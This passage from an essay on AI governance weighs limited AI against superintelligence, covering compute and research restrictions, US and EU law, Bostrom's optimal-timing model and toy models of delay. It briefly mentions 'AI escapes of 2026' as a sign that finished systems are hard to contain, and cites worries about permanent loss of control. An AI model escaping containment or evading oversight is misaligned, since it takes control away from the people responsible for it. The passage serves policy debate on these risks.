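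Davidson would start by freezing the supply of chips and letting methods improve slowly. If that failed, governments could still add chips later, but destroying valuable chips would be very hard. He concedes that better methods would leak to secret projects more easily than hardware, and he isn't sure which approach is safer.

Other critics want to restrict the research itself. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argues that if researchers can communicate freely, someone will probably publish a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make controls on data centres useless. He proposes security clearances for AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge, and points out that the United States has long restricted what experts may publish about radar and nuclear weapons. Plan A does nearly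 the opposite by requiring companies to publish their methods so that outsiders can judge the risks.

One of Plan A's authors replies that such restrictions would have some benefits but would also make it harder for the public to assess AI's dangers. He would consider them if there were enough political support. Another participant points out that if American and Chinese officials both learned an extremely efficient method, each government could run it secretly. The critic agrees that this would be very bad and says his main aim is to gain time.

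Restricting research would also affect the limited-AI strategy, because materials scientists use many of the same methods as other AI developers. MatterGen, for example, is a diffusion model, as are many image generators. A ban on publishing better learning methods would slow the improvement of narrow scientific models unless officials could tell harmless advances from dangerous ones, which would often be difficult.

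### What the law can do

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The AI Futures Project thinks the government could also make American companies slow their development now, with almost no preparation. That slowdown could begin before any treaty, but it would not restrain China.

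State law is weaker. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not limit their models' capabilities. It applies only to general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, so it does not cover small, narrow systems.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major federal proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to a moving ceiling because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would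 also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and none of the three proposals is law.

Blocking dangerous models is different from enforcing a fixed ceiling, because the regulator would have to judge each model. The best models are already becoming too capable for the tests to measure. Approval at release would also come too late to stop a company from using a model privately to build its successor. Amodei wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well, and would let states go further than federal law in most areas, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

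Lifland supports that power but sees more promise in capping the computing that companies use for AI research. Such a cap would suit the limited-AI strategy well, because a company could still study batteries with as much computing as it liked. Inspectors would need to tell the two kinds of work apart.

The European Union has the broadest powers now in force. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, which it might accept if it expected to earn more by exceeding the limit. Losing access to the European market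 would be a stronger deterrent.

The EU's AI Act doesn't limit how capable AI can be. It presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risks, and requires their developers to assess and reduce those risks. Developers of a program that only predicts battery voltages don't have these duties, which gives narrow systems a modest advantage. But the Act also exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research. Because that exemption depends on purpose rather than capability, it might also cover a powerful general research agent.

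### Buying and funding limited systems

Governments can also favour limited systems without banning anything. In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard for low power use when idle. The standard was voluntary, but manufacturers soon met it in most of their models because they wanted to sell to the government.

An energy department could set similar conditions for research AI, such as requiring suppliers to keep above-expert skill in narrow programs, build physical limits into laboratory equipment and let outsiders test the whole system. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reports that American agencies have already responded to the government's AI plan with new grants and purchasing arrangements. The agencies could attach such conditions to these grants and purchases.

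Conditions on public grants would influence laboratories more than the largest AI companies. The Genesis Mission's two rounds of project funding in 2026 came to about $450 million, roughly a thousandth of what the largest technology companies invested in 2025. A university that depends on public grants would probably accept the conditions, but a leading AI company could sell the government a limited AI for designing batteries and still build superintelligence separately.

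The money would change the game only if it depended on everything a company does. Suppose a government paid each company 1.5 points to stop. If B stopped, A would score 4.5 by stopping and 4 by going further. If B went further, A would score 2.5 by stopping and 2 by going further. Both companies would then stop. But the government would have to inspect all of their work, and the payment would have to exceed what the companies expected to gain from more powerful AI, which could be far more than any energy budget.

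Public money could more easily pay for better inspection. The think tank IFP recommends that the US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation fund research on verifying how others use AI, and that the government coordinate the building of a fully verifiable data centre. If governments mainly fear a catastrophe, as in the second version of the game, reliable inspection could be enough to persuade them to stop. Inspection would be useful even without a treaty, because a government that bought a limited research system could check that its supplier had kept to the limits.

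## Is it worth delaying superintelligence?

Even if every government kept to an agreed limit, people would go without any benefits superintelligence could have brought during the pause, and some would die before it came. Bostrom has written the most detailed case against waiting long.

### The cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from diseases that become more common with age. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that a superintelligence could cure those diseases and restore old people to youthful health. He therefore compares building it to heart surgery that might kill the patient today, but without which she will die soon, rather than to Russian roulette.

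He takes a person-affecting stance, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal stance would also count everyone who might live in the future, so extinction would count as far worse.

In his simplest model, people alive now have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let *x* be the chance that it kills everyone at once. Building it immediately raises life expectancy if

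(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. The cut-off depends heavily on the promised life extension, and would fall to 33% if superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years.

Bostrom also calculates how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. The best delay, in years, is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln(*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁))

Here *p* is the risk of catastrophe today and *r* is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before superintelligence and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 afterwards. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the best delay is eight months. If the formula gives zero or less, launching at once is best under the model.

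| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long delays make sense in this model only when the risk is high and research reduces it fairly slowly. If research barely reduces the risk, people die during the delay for little gain in safety, and if research reduces it very quickly, a short delay is enough.

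Other assumptions change the eight-month figure, but not to decades. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best delay becomes 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best delay drops to zero. Adding a typical reluctance to gamble with one's life raises it to 1.1 years.

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. He expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they have a finished AGI to study. Under the limited-AI strategy, developers would mostly do the opposite and pause before AGI exists. If Bostrom is right about when researchers learn most, a decade of limited AI would improve safety less than a decade spent studying the real system. But the rates of progress he assumes are guesses, and the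 AI escapes of 2026 show that a finished system can be hard to contain while people study it.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom leaves out future generations and what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens and the possibility that people live in a simulation. He says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Replying to readers online, he added that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, only that it may be part of a more complex view.

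His own essay *Astronomical Waste* (2003) shows how much depends on that choice. If future people count, even a very long delay that makes extinction less likely can be worthwhile. *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes this kind of reasoning and favours judging AI with the same tools as other policy questions.

### Three replies

One reader in the same online discussion argues that there are options besides superintelligence and stagnation, which is close to the case for limited AI. In this reader's view, people could get ambitious benefits from AI without giving it much autonomy or generality, and some of those benefits might help them better judge the later gamble on superintelligence.

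Bostrom doubts that AI short of superintelligence would quickly lower death rates, because new medicines need long trials. But he says that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they might sensibly wait 50 years for superintelligence. In one of his scenarios, AGI is already available and the risk starts at 80%. The best pause then rises from 6.3 to 18 years if death rates immediately fall to the level he expects after superintelligence. With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause stays at 1.3 years, because he expects most of the safety gains to come early.

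The commenter DaystarEld points out that Bostrom models safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such a medical advance is. His main tables therefore assume that no such advance will happen. The criticism is fair and matters for the limited-AI strategy, because the best delay depends partly on what limited AI can do for medicine.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes a moral objection. He thinks most ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom's models count the length and quality of people's lives but mostly leave out their other wishes, including the wish that humanity should continue after them. Häggström also argues that nobody should take such a risk without informed consent. He asks for consent from a solid majority of the world's population, because requiring unanimity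 would amount to a ban.

Requiring consent also raises a problem, because waiting would harm some people more than others. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early launch, and a healthy majority could outvote them. That is a reason to give their interests extra weight in the decision, but it doesn't entitle a company to decide for everyone.

Another reader tested how much the result depends on selfishness. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% starting risk that falls by a tenth each year, the delay grows from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at the end of it is about 6% instead of 19%. About a quarter of the people alive today would have died by then, but average life expectancy, counting them, would still be about 1,000 years. In this case, a fairly small concern for the future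 would overturn Bostrom's advice.

People can also want a delay even when they feel strongly about the benefits it would postpone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still calls for slower progress, so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

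### A toy model

A toy model can show which assumptions matter most, though its numbers are invented. Suppose superintelligence provides a benefit of 1 a year for 50 years, but has a 20% chance of destroying everything at the start. Building it now has an expected benefit of 0.8 × 50 = 40.

The alternative begins with ten years of limited AI, which provides a fraction *f* of that benefit each year and has a 2% chance of destroying everything. Superintelligence follows for the other 40 years, with a risk of 10%. This is worth

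0.98 × (10*f* + 0.9 × 40) = 0.98 × (10*f* + 36)

Waiting is better if limited AI can provide at least about half of the benefit (the two plans are equal at *f* ≈ 0.48), but this threshold changes quickly with the later risk.

| Risk of superintelligence after the wait | Share of the benefit that limited AI must provide | Yearly fall in risk during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | More than all of it | Risk rises |
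| 20% | 88% | None |
| 15% | 68% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 48% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 28% | 12.9% |
| 1% | 12% | 25.9% |

Each percentage point of later risk changes the required share by four points. If waiting ten years doesn't make superintelligence any safer, limited AI has to be nearly as good as superintelligence to justify the wait, but if waiting removes almost all of the risk, even mediocre limited AI is good enough.

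Nobody can measure these risks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a figure of 15%, and cites opinion surveys of more than 2,700 researchers in which 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster such as permanent loss of control. Amodei objects to treating AI risk as a matter of chance, since it depends on how people build AI. In the toy model, the later risk would therefore depend on what people do with the ten years. It may fall a long way if they spend the time on safety research, or rise if they spend it stockpiling chips. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, so a decade might be about right and a six-week delay would do almost nothing.

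The result also depends on the 50-year horizon. If the benefits lasted 500 years, building superintelligence now would be worth 400. Waiting would be worth about 432 even if limited AI provided no benefits, because a ten-year delay would still leave 490 years. Waiting would then be better whenever it brought the risk below about 17%.

Counting deaths, by contrast, favors building now. At Bostrom's death rate, about 22% of the people alive today would die during the ten-year wait. If only the interests of people alive today count, waiting is worth at most about 36, compared with 40 for building now, even if limited AI provides the full benefit in every other way. A longer horizon doesn't change this, because on this view losing 22% of people for certain is worse than the extra risk of losing everyone. Waiting would be better only if limited AI also lowered the death rate.

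For anyone who cares about humanity's long future, the later risk therefore determines whether delay is worthwhile. The death rate matters more to someone who counts only people alive today. Limited AI for energy can do little to lower that rate, but limited AI for medicine might lower it a lot.

### Keeping the option open

In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre argues that waiting is easier to correct than rushing. People can still build superintelligence after a delay, and almost everyone will still benefit, but they cannot try again if they rush and it kills them. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

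Option value can exist even if research never makes superintelligence any safer. Suppose that ten years of study would only reveal whether it is safe, with an 80% chance that it is. If it is safe, people build it. If it isn't, they keep limited AI for all 50 years. Ignoring any further risk from limited AI, this plan is worth

0.98 × (0.8 × (10*f* + 40) + 0.2 × 50*f*) = 0.98 × (32 + 18*f*)

This is better than building now if *f* is above about 0.49. The gain comes entirely from being able to say no.

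It also assumes a perfect test, which nobody has. Bostrom models tests that can separate terrible systems from passable ones but can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. In one of his scenarios, such tests reduce the average risk at launch only from 22.9% to 20.6%.

Waiting can itself be dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares how much an extra month of research reduces the risk of later development with the danger people face during that month. In its toy model, the first month of waiting lowers the later risk by about 0.12 percentage points, while limited AI adds about 0.02, so waiting makes people safer overall. The comparison assumes that a developer later resumes the same path at the same pace, which is unlikely if its computing power has grown during the pause.

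The option can also be lost. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, including a short pause becoming a permanent ban. Each new group of officials might have its own reasons to delay the launch. People who die during the wait lose the option even if the pause ends, so Aguirre's "almost everyone" is an overstatement if the wait lasts decades.

Some people would consider a permanent ban a success. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), call for a worldwide ban with no end date, although Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further, arguing that people can never reliably control something much more intelligent than they are, so no amount of waiting would make it safe. Others object that even a kind superintelligence would leave people with no important decisions to make.

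In the toy model, keeping limited AI for all 50 years, at a 2% risk each decade, beats building superintelligence after ten years only if *f*, the share of superintelligence's benefit that limited AI provides, is above 0.95. If the risk from building superintelligence then were 50% instead of 10%, limited AI would need to provide only 53% of the benefit. If superintelligence were certain to kill everyone, any benefit from limited AI would be enough. Supporters of a permanent ban therefore have to believe that the danger will stay very high, or that superintelligence would take away something its material benefits cannot replace. The first belief may turn out to be true. A long pause would be a good way to find out, and people can agree to one without settling the question first.

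### Are energy problems as urgent as ageing?

Bostrom's result depends on ageing and disease. Charles Jones (2023) helps show what happens without them in *The A.I. Dilemma*, where he asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for higher incomes. He notes that Americans value a year of life at about six times what an average person consumes in a year. He then considers an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone.

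His answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people who are already rich. If it loses value slowly, people should run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If it loses value faster, as economists also often assume, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should not start in either case.

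With the second assumption, Jones's measure of wellbeing is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption and today's American level is 1. Wellbeing today is therefore 6, and it can never exceed 7. On the estimate given earlier, free energy would raise output by about 2.7%. That would lift wellbeing to about 6.03 and justify a one-off extinction risk of only 0.4%. Even unlimited consumption would justify a risk of no more than 14%, well below the toy model's 20%. Jones finds that longer lives, however, can justify much larger risks, because people would be risking years of life to gain more of them.

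Energy also affects how long people live, though much less than ageing does.

| Cause of death | Rough number of deaths a day |
|---|---|
| All causes | 170,000 |
| Outdoor air pollution from fossil fuels | 14,000 |
| Smoke from cooking fires and stoves | 9,000 |
| Climate change, 2030–2050 | 700 |

The fossil-fuel figure comes from a 2023 study led by Jos Lelieveld, and other estimates differ widely. The last two are from the World Health Organization, whose climate estimate is probably too low because it covers only heat, malaria, diarrhoea and malnutrition. Together, the two kinds of air pollution cause roughly one death in eight. But people already know how to prevent most of these deaths without a superintelligence, by using cleaner stoves, electric vehicles and power stations that don't burn coal.

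Climate change is the best energy-related argument against a long delay, because some of the damage is permanent. People emit about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The UN climate panel's central estimate is 0.45 °C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes, so ten more years at this rate would add about 0.18 °C. Extinct species would not return, and melting ice sheets would keep raising sea levels for centuries.

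A ten-year delay would add less than the full 0.18 °C of warming, because superintelligence could not end all emissions on the day it arrived. Even with robots, replacing power stations, steelworks and a billion cars would take years. Although climate change could kill millions of people, very few scientists expect it to kill everyone, so most people would still be alive to use superintelligence later.

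Resource scarcity is less urgent still. In 1970 the world had about 280 million tonnes of known copper reserves. Miners have since dug up more than twice that, yet reserves have grown to nearly a billion tonnes because higher prices and better methods made poorer ore worth mining. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers look for substitutes, as battery makers did by switching from cobalt to iron. Fresh water can be a more serious problem, since a farming region that empties its aquifer may have no affordable replacement. Cheap power for desalination would help, though mainly near the coast.

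Some experts think existing technology is enough. The Stanford engineer Mark Jacobson argues in *No Miracles Needed* (2023) that wind, water and solar power could supply all the world's energy, and that about 95% of the necessary technology is already on sale. In 2017, Christopher Clack and 20 other researchers criticised an earlier version of his plan for the United States, partly because it assumed far more hydroelectric power than they thought possible. The IEA takes a middle position. It had estimated that almost half of the emissions cuts would need technologies still in development, but by 2023 it had lowered that share to about 35%.

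If Jacobson is right, energy gives people almost no reason to hurry towards superintelligence, and little reason to accept new risks from limited AI. Governments would do better to build power lines and lend to poor countries, where most of the roughly 700 million people without electricity live. If the agency is closer to the truth, aviation, steel and long-term storage still need better or cheaper technology, and limited AI could help with all three during a pause.
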